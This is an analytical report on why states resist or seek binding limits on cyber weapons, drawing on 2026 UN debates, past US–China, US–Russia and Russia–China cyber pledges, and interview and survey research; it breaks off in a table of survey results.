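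The Mechanism has two working groups, with first meetings scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* says that one, led by Australia and Egypt, will cover new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will cover the basic capacities states need to protect it. Neither topic concerns limits on weapons. Russia announced a proposal for cyber exercises under UN auspices, mainly to help developing countries. The July session produced working arrangements but no new restraints on states.

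### Why the United States and its allies refuse

The session's debate on international law on 22 July 2026 is the clearest evidence of what governments say about a treaty. The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the morning, and a UN transcript of the afternoon includes the American statement.

The American delegate said that existing law "remains fit for purpose" and that the United States would not support any text suggesting otherwise. She called attempts to reopen the question "a stalking horse for treaty-making". South Korea considered existing law sufficient, and Israel saw no need for a new instrument. Ireland thought new rules premature because gaps in states' shared understanding of the law did not necessarily mean that the law itself had significant gaps. Ukraine went furthest, opposing any new rules, binding or not.

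Britain gave the clearest sign that states want to keep their cyber weapons when it told the meeting that states have the right to exercise cyber capabilities within the limits of international law, as they do in other domains. The 2025 objection to the phrase "exclusively peaceful purposes" also suggests this.

States addressed their disagreement over what to limit less directly. Portugal focused mostly on freedom of expression across borders, including anonymous expression, and insisted that states already have a binding duty to protect it. A treaty of the kind Russia and China outlined in 2011 could conflict with that duty.

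Governments barely mentioned the expectation that rivals would cheat. France came closest when it regretted that the keenest supporters of a treaty were now violating existing law, referring mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine. No government that opposed new obligations gave the difficulty of verifying them as its reason. This is surprising if fear of cheating is the main obstacle, because citing that fear would let a government blame its rival, while admitting that it wants to keep its own weapons would not. But the agenda item was about gaps in the law, which invited legal answers, and diplomats may have saved their doubts about compliance for another setting.

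Analysts outside the negotiations discuss cheating much more. In *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a US Air War College paper that does not represent official policy, Rogers (2010) expected states to classify their attack tools as espionage tools, which a treaty would probably not cover. They could also make token disclosures of programs that no longer worked. She feared that monitoring might even start an arms race, because governments would study and build on the techniques others revealed. Glennon gives more weight to uncertainty about relative gains, and doubts that governments will regulate their core security interests based on guesses. He also expects them to tolerate small, anonymous attacks as long as weapons like Stuxnet seem worth more than the damage those attacks cause.

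### Why Russia and China ask for a treaty

Russia argues that voluntary norms do not ensure compliance and that states interpret them differently. Its delegate said on 22 July that only binding rules could solve both problems. He also said that the technology is too unusual for existing law to apply automatically and in full, and he offered a concept for a UN convention on international information security, which Russia had circulated in 2023 with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. China called the concept a very good basis for discussion. It said that the taboo on cyber warfare had been broken, and it worried about large technology companies taking part in other countries' wars, which makes civilians harder to distinguish from combatants.

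The argument about compliance is only partly convincing. Binding rules would make a breach unlawful and, if drafted precisely, could settle some differences of interpretation, but they would not help anyone detect a breach.

Russia and Iran both cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia initiated and 78 countries had signed by July. Iran argued that the convention would have been unnecessary if existing law had been adequate. But the convention covers crime, so it shows only that states can agree on a digital treaty. It is weak evidence that the law on states' own military operations has gaps.

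Cuba argues that a cyber operation is not an armed attack, because it lacks the physical characteristics of one, and that treating it as one would allow the victim to claim a right to respond with military force. It therefore rejects the automatic application of humanitarian law to cyberspace, which it sees as a step towards militarisation, and wants a treaty negotiated at the UN instead. Venezuela takes a similar view. Both governments see a treaty as a way to restrain retaliation as well as attack. Brazil, Ireland and many others answered that humanitarian law limits the suffering in a war and does not give anyone the right to start one.

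### States in neither camp

Algeria supports a treaty, arguing that countries able to agree on eleven voluntary norms should be able to agree on binding ones. Brazil was more cautious but saw no contradiction between applying existing law and later adding specific rules. Cameroon would consider new obligations if a careful study found gaps, but did not want anyone to assume in advance that gaps existed. Malawi thought the biggest gap was between the law and what states do to carry it out.

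Kiribati asked for patience over new cyber rules, for a reason that does not fit the usual explanations. It has about 120,000 people, no significant army and no means of retaliating against a cyber attack, so international law is, in its delegate's words, "the only defenses we have". A ban on cyber weapons would take no capability away from it, and a rival's cheating would leave it no more exposed than it already is. But its delegation of three people had spent three years on the cybercrime convention, after which its networks at home were "not one day better defended". The Pacific Islands Forum, a regional group that includes Australia and New Zealand, also wanted states to have time to build up legal expertise before any talks on new obligations.

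Some of the reluctance to negotiate comes from governments that have no cyber weapons to give up but too few lawyers for the negotiations. Money and training could change that, but a meaningful treaty would also need the states that have the weapons.

The camps also overlap. Switzerland spoke for 33 states that wanted more work on how existing law applies. They included Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico, Senegal and most of the European Union. A state can support that work and still want a treaty later, as Brazil's own statement shows.

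### Are the Russian and Chinese proposals insincere?

Two governments with large offensive programmes keep asking for a treaty. The programmes alone are weak evidence that the requests are insincere, though critics find the combination suspicious. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state arms while there is no limit, even though it would prefer a limit that bound both sides. American governments, for example, built nuclear weapons throughout the talks on limiting them.

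Russia and China may also have had self-interested reasons for proposing their codes. The codes would not have required either government to disband any cyber units, and the 2015 revision removed even the promise not to spread information weapons. In July 2026, China asked major countries to use cyber technologies "with caution" during armed conflicts, which assumes that they will use them. A treaty like this could restrain American operations and foreign criticism while leaving most of Russia's and China's own arsenals alone. A government that is confident the United States will refuse can also propose nearly anything without expecting to be bound by it.

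Russia's conduct weakens its case for a binding cyber treaty. In December 2015, about six months after a UN expert group agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies such accusations, and it could add that the norm was voluntary, which is its argument for a treaty. But the UN Charter is binding and did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, so there is little reason to think a cyber treaty would restrain Russia more than the Charter does.

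Other states have proposed a voluntary checklist of steps to carry out the norms. Russia is willing to discuss it only if it does not turn into reporting by some states to others, which Russia considers contrary to the UN Charter. Russia says treaty obligations would be different, since states can implement only what binds them. It could make this position much more believable by offering to let foreigners check its own compliance, but its statement of 22 July contained no such offer. The statement did ask for a rule that states must provide evidence when they accuse one another of cyber attacks. Such a rule would protect innocent states from false charges, but it would also help a careful attacker whose victim wants to keep its sources secret.

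The cybercrime convention is the best test of Russia's position, because it is a treaty Russia sought and obtained. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts that Moscow wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but ended up with hacking and fraud. The government still planned to submit the convention to parliament for ratification by the end of 2026, though with reservations of unknown scope. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, so those offences may come up again. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, regards that meeting as another opening for Russia's "information control agenda".

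This history suggests that Russia wants treaties and will settle for less than it asked for. It seems to want control over information most, and perhaps protection from accusation and reprisal. It has shown much less interest in limits on its own ability to attack. The same judgment is more tentative for China, because China has mostly supported Russian texts and said little about what it would accept in a treaty of its own.

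### Is the Western appeal to existing law a pretext?

The United States and its allies do not seem to cite existing law merely to protect their weapons. Washington has made the argument since at least 2004, apparently not only when it was useful, and Ireland, a neutral country with small armed forces, makes it as well. Western states have also mostly tried to make the law clearer, though vague law would constrain them less. They pressed for detail in 2017 and wanted humanitarian law in the 2025 report, and many of them have published their legal positions. By July 2026 more than a hundred states had done so, alone or through a regional body.

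The argument that existing law is adequate is weaker than its supporters suggest. New Zealand, which opposes new obligations for now, acknowledged that states have not settled when a cyber operation becomes coercive enough to count as unlawful intervention. Israel holds that existing law is adequate but that rules developed for the physical world should not automatically apply to cyberspace in the same way. Together, these positions leave states a good deal of freedom. The Red Cross asked governments to consider whether existing law provides enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities or whether those capabilities need further limits.

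The norms do little to fill the gap either. Meyer writes that states have often broken them, citing malware that governments have apparently placed in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had put such code into Russia's power grid.

Existing law also leaves states free to build and keep cyber weapons. A government that calls the law sufficient therefore implies that it sees no need to limit possession. Its legal argument is probably both sincere and partly motivated by a wish to keep these weapons. France, the United States and others resisted even new voluntary norms in 2025, so they object to more than binding treaties. They said that it was too soon for new norms, that there was no consensus on them, and that they would burden states still struggling with the old ones.

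### What the votes can and cannot show

The General Assembly has adopted many cyber resolutions without a vote. These are some of the most important recorded votes.

| Year | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Russia's regular text on information security (60/45) | 177 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | Russian text creating an open working group (73/27) | 119 | 46 | 14 |
| 2018 | American text creating an expert group (73/266) | 138 | 12 | 16 |
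| 2020 | Russian text creating a second working group (75/240) | 92 | 50 | 21 |
| 2022 | French-led text on a permanent programme of action (77/37) | 156 | 7 | 14 |

In 2005 the United States cast the only vote against the Russian text. Under President Obama it stopped opposing the text in 2009 and co-sponsored it in 2010, having decided that taking part was better than being isolated. It was still no more willing to sign a treaty.

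In 2018 most Western states voted against the Russian resolution, and Russia and China voted against the American one. The UN has 193 members and the votes in favour of the two texts total 257, so at least 64 states voted for both. Those states were hardly choosing a side over a treaty. Many smaller countries had never had a seat in an expert group and had good reason to want a forum they could join, whoever proposed it.

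Support for Russia's text fell to 92 votes in 2020. Russia was asking for a second working group before the first had finished, and some governments objected to the timing, so the drop does not necessarily mean that fewer states wanted binding rules.

None of these resolutions would have required a state to give up a weapon or accept inspections. Votes can show which forum a government prefers, which other governments it sides with and how isolated it is. But a no vote could come from a government that would accept limits if its rivals did, or from one that would refuse them regardless. A government may also vote yes without being willing to be bound, because it can safely support a treaty that it expects others to block.

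Consensus is even harder to interpret, because it means only that no state objected strongly enough to stop the text. It was still an achievement in 2025, when the General Assembly's disarmament committee held recorded votes on 49 of the 63 texts it adopted, by the UN's count. Every decision in the Global Mechanism needs consensus, so Russia can keep proposing a treaty without showing what it would give up, and the United States can block one without saying whether any guarantee of Russian compliance would change its position.

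## Have rivals ever kept a mutual promise of restraint in cyberspace?

A promise between two rivals is easier to test than a vote at the United Nations, because outsiders can compare what each side's hackers did before and after it. In the best-documented case, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised in September 2015 that their countries would not steal trade secrets to help their own companies. Chinese hacking of American firms stayed well below its earlier level for about two years afterwards. But much of the fall came before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken it.

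That promise did not cover cyber weapons. Three other cases come closer to limiting attacks, but both sides made a specific commitment in only one of them.

| Case | Promise | What outsiders could see | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, September 2015 | No state theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Break-ins at companies, but often not their purpose | Threat of American sanctions |
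| United States and China, talks on infrastructure, 2015 | Only general support for UN norms | Damage from an attack, and hidden access if someone found it | None agreed |
| United States and Russia, 2021 | None in public from Russia, which Biden asked to treat 16 sectors as off limits | Ransomware attacks and arrests | Threat of an American response |
| Russia and China, May 2015 | No computer attacks on each other | Break-ins reported by security companies | None made public |

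### What Obama and Xi promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's visit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give companies or industries a competitive edge. Intellectual property included trade secrets and other private business data.

This narrow promise binds governments, so a theft by private hackers breaks it only if the state knowingly supported them. According to the White House transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. Obama asked only that neither government sponsor such thefts and that both act against private hackers they learned of.

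The promise also depended on intent. A Chinese agency could still steal the design of an American fighter for China's air force, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer sell aircraft. To prove a breach, the United States would have to know who used the stolen data and for what. The promise did not cover spying on governments, even on the scale of that year's theft from the Office of Personnel Management. *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* (Litwak and King, 2015) considers that theft traditional espionage and cites a report that the American intelligence director, James Clapper, grudgingly admired it and said his own agencies would do the same. The promise also did not restrict attacks that disrupt or destroy computers.

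The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold ministerial talks twice a year, and to set up a hotline. They carried out much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, records that they held talks in December 2015 and June 2016, and that China announced in August 2016 that the hotline was working.

The promise was mutual in form, but Obama said at the news conference that the United States did not engage in this kind of theft anyway. Goldsmith's objection to a ban on attacking banks applies here too, because a rival has no reason to make concessions in return for restraint it is already getting. China must have had some other reason to agree, and the most obvious is the U.S. threat of sanctions.

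### The threat of sanctions

In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious malicious cyber activity, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to sanction Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. He also told business leaders that the United States was preparing measures that would seriously strain relations if the two countries did not resolve the matter.

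Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place after the agreement. Standing next to Xi, he said the United States could impose them for past or future thefts, and that the question now was whether actions would follow words.

If this threat is why China complied, the pledge is an example of deterrence more than of reciprocity. The United States threatened to answer further theft with a financial penalty, not by stealing Chinese trade secrets in return. It could impose that penalty openly and without revealing any cyber weapon. A similar threat could back a limit on cyber weapons, but only if the victim could detect a breach and was willing to accept the economic cost of punishing it.

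### How much did Chinese hacking fall?

Most of the evidence comes from the American security company FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. The company counted a compromise each time one of these groups remotely entered a victim's network. It found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. The data came from breach investigations, customer networks the company monitored, and its threat-detection products.

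FireEye plotted how many compromises were active each month. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak, just over 70, in September 2013 and reports a fall to 10 by the beginning of September 2015. If both accounts are right, activity fell by three quarters in the summer of 2015, before the pledge. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) also places the steepest drop that summer.

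Some news reports misleadingly describe these figures as attacks per month. The chart covers 40 months, so 262 compromises is an average of fewer than seven new ones a month. For more than 70 to be active at once, many must have lasted for months. The number of active compromises could therefore have fallen partly because companies got quicker at finding and removing intruders.

FireEye also saw only part of the activity, and how much it saw in each region depended on its customers there. But others noticed a decline too. Michael Rogers, the director of the NSA, told Congress in April 2016 that hacking from China had decreased. A researcher at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, told Dark Reading that Chinese-speaking groups went almost silent in the United States and Britain after Xi made similar agreements with both countries. In *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization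 and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016), who had been sceptical of the agreement, acknowledged the decline.

So the fall is well established, but it does not prove that China complied. The count includes espionage that the pledge allowed, and FireEye often could not tell whether an intrusion broke the pledge. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group gathered files at an American technology company about navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. Two American firms that Chinese groups hacked in 2016 had government contracts, so the hackers may have been looking for military secrets. In June 2016, a senior American official told Reuters that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying.

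### Why did it fall?

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it, though American pressure could have. American prosecutors charged the five Chinese army officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, attributed the decline partly to the charges, the embarrassment of a 2013 report on the officers' unit, and the later threat of sanctions.

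The timing fits the threat of sanctions less well. If the number of active compromises had already fallen to 10 by the start of September 2015, most of the summer drop came before newspapers reported that sanctions were on the way. Beijing may have taken the April order seriously, or American officials may have warned it privately. FireEye suggests that China may instead have held back to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

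Others attribute the decline to changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the army, and a FireEye manager quoted in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) thought this might have caused an "administrative lull in operations". But the army didn't put its cyber operations under a new command until 31 December 2015, after most of the decline. Preparations for the change could have disrupted the hackers earlier, though there is little direct evidence that they did.

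Corruption may be a better explanation. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had "hired" the officers' unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Some of the hacking may therefore have been private business by army units, which Xi wanted to stop for his own reasons. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. If he was right, Beijing gave up very little by keeping the promise, although some companies and army units lost a good deal.

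Another possibility is that the hackers had become harder to detect. Chinese groups had been careless, and some had logged in to their personal Facebook accounts through the army's hacking infrastructure. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, thought they had probably been told to keep stealing anything valuable, but less obviously. In that case, the number of detected break-ins would fall even if the thefts continued.

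Some groups also changed targets. The security company Kaspersky saw Chinese attacks on Russian targets rise by 300 percent within two months, and CrowdStrike also saw more hacking of Russia. This makes a general lull less likely, at least for these groups, which were evidently still active.

The best explanation is probably that American pressure added to the reasons Xi already had to control the thefts, and that the pledge let him publicly promise something he was partly doing anyway. Kaspersky's observation of silence after the signing is the best evidence that the pledge itself had some effect, but activity was already low by then and the observation comes from one company.

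### The return of commercial theft

For more than two years, American intelligence officials said that Chinese hacking had not returned to its old level. In May 2017 the intelligence director, Dan Coats, testified that the activity private experts were finding was "at volumes significantly lower" than before the 2015 commitments, as CyberScoop reported. Lawfare's *Intel Chiefs Testify on Global Threats, Cybersecurity and Elections* notes that Coats said much the same in 2018 but not in 2019, when he called China's espionage threat persistent.

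By then, other parts of the government were accusing China of breaking its promise. In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative, building a case for tariffs, alleged a violation. The State Department sounded more cautious. In July it was still monitoring China's commitment and was open to more dialogue, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). In November a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. China denied the charges.

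These statements do not necessarily conflict. China could have been hacking less overall while still stealing some trade secrets, so it is hard to say when it broke the promise, or whether it ever kept it completely. The 2014 charges were against army officers, while the 2018 charges involved a civilian agency. This fits the idea that Beijing had moved some of the work to more careful hackers, but two indictments are not enough to establish it.

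The trade war may have weakened China's reason to comply. Once the United States had imposed tariffs, partly over technology theft, China had less to lose by continuing the theft. But the tariffs began in July 2018, after the Trade Representative's accusation, so they cannot explain any earlier breach.

After the alleged breach, the United States sought another promise from China, this time with penalties attached. The Trump administration had reaffirmed the 2015 commitments with Beijing in October 2017. In January 2020, more than a year after Joyce's accusation, the two countries signed a trade agreement in which China undertook to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade-secret theft under its own law. The United States could respond with tariffs if China did not comply. The obligation mainly concerned private offenders and was a small part of a large commercial deal.

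### Sparing infrastructure in peacetime

A few days before Xi's visit, the *New York Times* reported that the two governments were also discussing something much closer to arms control, a promise by each not to be the first to use cyber weapons to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In *Don’t Get Too Excited About A US-China Arms Control Agreement for Cyber*, Goldsmith (2015) doubted they could make such a promise work. He pointed out that much American military and intelligence traffic runs over private networks, so the two sides would struggle to agree on what counted as civilian infrastructure. He also thought any serious limit would have to cover hidden code that an attacker could activate later, but this code often looks the same as code for spying. A binding agreement would also need 67 votes in the US Senate, which he did not expect it to get without very reliable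 verification.

The governments announced no such promise. They welcomed the UN experts' report of that year, which included the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and agreed to set up a group of senior experts to discuss norms. An American official had called the expected result a "generic embrace" of the UN's code of conduct. The senior experts met in May 2016 but announced no new commitment.

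Chinese hackers later broke into the kind of infrastructure the talks had been about. A group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon began breaking into organisations on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases, in mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists victims in communications, utilities, transport, shipping and government. When Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, it judged with medium confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. American officials have since connected the campaign with a possible war over Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the operation at a private meeting in December 2024, and that the Americans took their remarks as a warning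 about Taiwan.

The access is well documented, but its purpose is inferred from the choice of targets and from how little the hackers seemed to steal. The access would not necessarily have broken even the promise under discussion in 2015, which concerned the use of cyber weapons in peacetime. A state could keep that promise while preparing to shut down a rival's ports on the first day of a war. There is no public evidence that China or the United States has crippled the other's infrastructure with a cyber attack, so both have so far behaved as though they had made the promise. Fear of retaliation could explain this restraint without any agreement.

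The United States has tried to deny the hackers access. In August 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that American authorities had disrupted a campaign that had used hijacked internet-connected devices against important industries and federal agencies for years. But Volt Typhoon has proved hard to get rid of. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, describes research that traced a further three-year operation and cites sources who say it reached Energy Department facilities. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group frequently switched between hijacked devices and got into hundreds of infrastructure networks.

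Washington and Beijing have not announced any new talks on sparing infrastructure. The discovery of Volt Typhoon probably made an agreement harder, since American negotiators would now want the hackers out first and have no good way to confirm that they had gone. But the 2015 talks had stalled six years before the group's first known break-ins, so Volt Typhoon cannot have caused the original failure. The two governments have also continued to talk about other dangerous technologies, including AI.

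### Biden's list of sixteen sectors

In May 2021 a criminal gang's ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, caused a shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline. The pipeline supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. American officials believed the gang was based in Russia but did not accuse the Russian government of directing it.

When President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June, he gave him a list of the 16 sectors that the United States classifies as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, and food and agriculture. Biden said these should be off limits to attack. Putin agreed that experts from both countries should discuss the matter but did not publicly accept the list, and Biden did not publicly offer to spare the same sectors in Russia. Biden told reporters that he had asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's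 oil fields, and that the United States would respond if Russia violated basic norms. Biden had made a demand and backed it with a threat, and Putin had promised little.

Attacks continued for some months. In July REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, struck as many as 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya, and Biden called Putin to demand action. The gang's websites disappeared a few days later, but neither government explained why. In September another gang attacked a large grain cooperative in Iowa, although food and agriculture was on Biden's list. That month the FBI's deputy director said he saw no indication that Russia had cracked down.

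On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had detained members of REvil at the request of the United States and had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 people. An American official said one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. The arrests are the clearest documented example of Russia acting on an American request about cyber attacks.

Russia's motive is less clear. It had massed troops around Ukraine and was negotiating with Washington, so it may have wanted to show what the United States would lose if relations collapsed. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a Russian official said the United States had closed the channel for discussing cyber security. Russian courts later convicted several of the REvil suspects, and in 2025 a court released four of them for time already served.

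The war did more than any cyber attack to end these talks. Water systems were also on the list. In January 2024, when Russia had little cooperation left to lose, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas. A pro-Russian group claimed responsibility, and researchers connected it with Russian military intelligence.

### The pledge between Russia and China

Russia and China, which are partners as well as rivals, agreed in May 2015 not to interfere with each other's information resources, including by computer attack. The agreement made no public provision for inspections or penalties.

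Within months, security companies were finding more Chinese hacking of Russia. FireEye reported that in the second half of 2015 suspected Chinese groups had sent deceptive emails to what appeared to be Russian defence organisations and to an engineering company serving the energy sector. A Kaspersky researcher told Reuters about a flurry of espionage against Russian government agencies and technology companies from late that year. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese groups had repeatedly broken into Russian companies and agencies since the invasion of Ukraine, apparently looking for military secrets.

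If stealing information counts as a computer attack or as interference, China probably broke the agreement within a year. If only disruption counts, there is no public evidence that either side broke it, but two countries that need each other have little reason to disable each other's networks even without an agreement.

Russia did not publicly accuse China, and the two governments promised closer cooperation on information security in a joint statement in February 2022. Russia may have valued China's support more than an end to Chinese spying. It may also have expected the spying from the start, since it would hardly have wanted to stop its own spying on China.

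## What do interviews, surveys and statistics show about attitudes to restraint?

Votes, treaties and hacking campaigns often don't show why governments act as they do, so researchers have interviewed experts, compared countries statistically and run survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of the same story. Few of these studies deal with limits on cyber weapons. Most of what is known about mistrust comes from surveys on nuclear treaties, and most surveys about cyber attacks cover how to use or respond to them, not whether to limit them.

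### Ten expert interviews

*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) reports interviews with ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, held in December 2021 and January 2022. Most of the experts had a background in political science, and some worked on policy. The researchers asked open questions, kept the answers anonymous and compared them with published literature.

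The experts named much the same obstacles as those found in the literature. There is no agreed definition of a cyber weapon, attackers and defenders use the same tools, and compliance is hard to check. The technology changes quickly, private companies own most of the infrastructure, and governments lack the political will. The experts mentioned definitions and political will much more often than any other obstacle. More than half raised the problem of definition, and one denied that cyber weapons exist at all. The experts also gave political will more weight than it receives in the literature, perhaps because much of that literature dates from before 2016, when relations between the major powers were better.

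But "political will" covers two different reasons for refusing a limit. One expert said governments would keep their cyber weapons either because the weapons were becoming very useful or because "they're afraid that their competitors will cheat and lie". In their appendix, Reinhold and colleagues quote an answer that mentions only usefulness, for military operations, intelligence and corporate espionage, and includes the line "governments are not going to give up the advantage". The researchers grouped both reasons together, so their results do not show how many experts thought fear of cheating mattered more.

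Experts tended to mention definitions and political will when the interviewer asked about the main challenges. They brought up verification and the dual use of tools mostly when discussing how an agreement would work in practice. This is weak evidence that they did not see fear of secret cheating as the main thing holding governments back, since verification would probably have come up sooner if they had. But one expert did name verification among the most important obstacles, and none of the published questions asked whether governments would sign if they could be sure their rivals would comply.

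Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter advise states to prohibit certain actions rather than try to control the tools. In *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), ESMT Berlin's press release about the study, Pleil explains that the experts saw no chance of verifying a limit on tools because the necessary inspections would be too intrusive. A ban on actions would not depend on a definition of the weapon or go out of date as the technology changed, but it would still depend on attribution and would not create political will. One expert thought that only non-binding norms were possible for the time being.

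Reinhold and his co-authors acknowledge several limits to the study, which he reprinted in his doctoral thesis. Everyone they interviewed came from the global North, and few had technical training. No second researcher checked how they had sorted the answers. Some of the interviewees had also written part of the literature, so it is not surprising that the interviews agree with it. The interviews took place just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed some of the experts' minds.

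### Do countries with strong cyber forces cooperate less?

If states refuse limits because they value their own weapons, the best-armed states should be the least cooperative. Ruohonen (2020), in *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, tested this idea on 29 countries, using an index of national cyber power compiled at Harvard University. He measured cooperation by the number and formality of a country's international agreements on cyber security, and by its endorsement of norms. The index scores endorsement on eleven criteria, mostly participation in international bodies.

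Ruohonen expected less cooperation from countries with more military cyber capability, and from countries that had used or openly advertised their cyber power. He expected more from small states (Estonia, Lithuania, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland). He rejected all three hypotheses and concluded that cyber power seems neither to encourage nor to discourage cooperation.

Ruohonen found almost no relationship between endorsing norms and either using cyber power or being a small state. The result for military capability is less clear. He measured capability by a country's military cyber strategy, the size of its cyber forces and the age of its cyber command. It had a correlation of −0.48 with the endorsement of norms, which is fairly strong and statistically significant. He discounted this correlation mainly because the regression coefficient was below 0.001, but the size of a coefficient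 depends on the units. A regression of weight on height would also give a tiny coefficient if height were measured in micrometres, however closely the two were related.

When he used the index's own, broader score for capability, the relationship reversed, and countries with higher scores endorsed norms more. This may be because the broader score partly reflects wealth and technical development, and rich countries can afford to send delegations to more meetings. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how capability is measured, so "no effect" slightly oversimplifies his findings.

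The sample is also small. With 29 countries, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.37 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. For example, the correlation between military capability and agreements was −0.32, just short of that threshold.

A more serious problem is that these measures of cooperation are weak evidence of willingness to give up weapons, because a state can join every committee and keep its whole arsenal. The United States scores high on both measures, although it has resisted a treaty since Russia first proposed one. Ruohonen's data also don't record what each government expected its rivals to do, so they cannot show whether mistrust held any of them back.

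### Does a partner's cheating change people's minds?

Survey experiments can test the effect of cheating directly, because the researcher decides whether the other country cheats. *Individuals or Issues?* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer 2019), a conference draft, reports one conducted in February 2018 with 1,851 people in the United States and 1,850 in Germany. Each participant read about a country that had agreed five years earlier to cooperate with their own on one of eight subjects. These included trade, foreign investment, the environment, torture, nuclear weapons, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyber weapons. In some versions the country had recently broken the agreement, for instance by starting to develop nuclear weapons. The researchers also varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was rich, and whether it usually supported the participant's country.

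Participants then said whether their government should end the cooperation and whether it should commit the same breach itself. They were much more willing to respond in kind on trade and investment than on any other subject. They were about as reluctant to respond in kind to breaches involving biological and chemical weapons as to answer torture with torture, and only slightly less reluctant with nuclear weapons. Support for ending the cooperation varied less between subjects.

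People thus distinguish between leaving a broken agreement and copying the breach. A government that expects its rival to cheat on a cyber limit may assume that its voters would want it to arm in response. Their view probably depends on whether they see cyber weapons as more like tariffs or germ weapons, which Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer did not ask them.

The researchers also measured how strongly each person believed in returning favours and punishing unfairness. For example, they asked for the smallest share of a sum of money that the person would accept from someone dividing it. These attitudes mattered more for weapons, torture and the environment than for trade and investment. But the subject usually made more difference than how much a person cared about reciprocity.

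The researchers counted as "non-reciprocal" both people who would stay in an agreement after their partner had cheated, and so accept restraint without reciprocity, and people who would abandon a partner that had complied, and so reject restraint despite reciprocity. This grouping hides the difference between conditional and unconditional refusal. Anyone with the original data could count the two groups separately. The number who wanted to develop nuclear weapons although their partner had complied would be a rough measure of unconditional refusal.

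A 2016 experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz came closer to the conditions of an arms race. He asked Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human direction. Support for developing them rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. At least some of the public's willingness to arm therefore depends on what others do. However, Horowitz did not offer participants a mutual ban, so we don't know how many would have given up the weapons if everyone else had.

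### Support for nuclear treaties despite mistrust

Many Americans who expect Russia or China to cheat still want to negotiate with them. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in September and October 2023, after Russia had suspended its participation in New START. Only 14 percent opposed negotiating a replacement for that treaty with Russia, and 88 percent supported talks with China. Even among Republicans and independents, about 85 percent favoured talks with each country.

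The researchers also asked for the most compelling reason against such talks. The answers come closer than anything else in these surveys to comparing conditional and unconditional refusal.

| Most compelling reason against talks | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| The other country would cheat | 29% | 39% |
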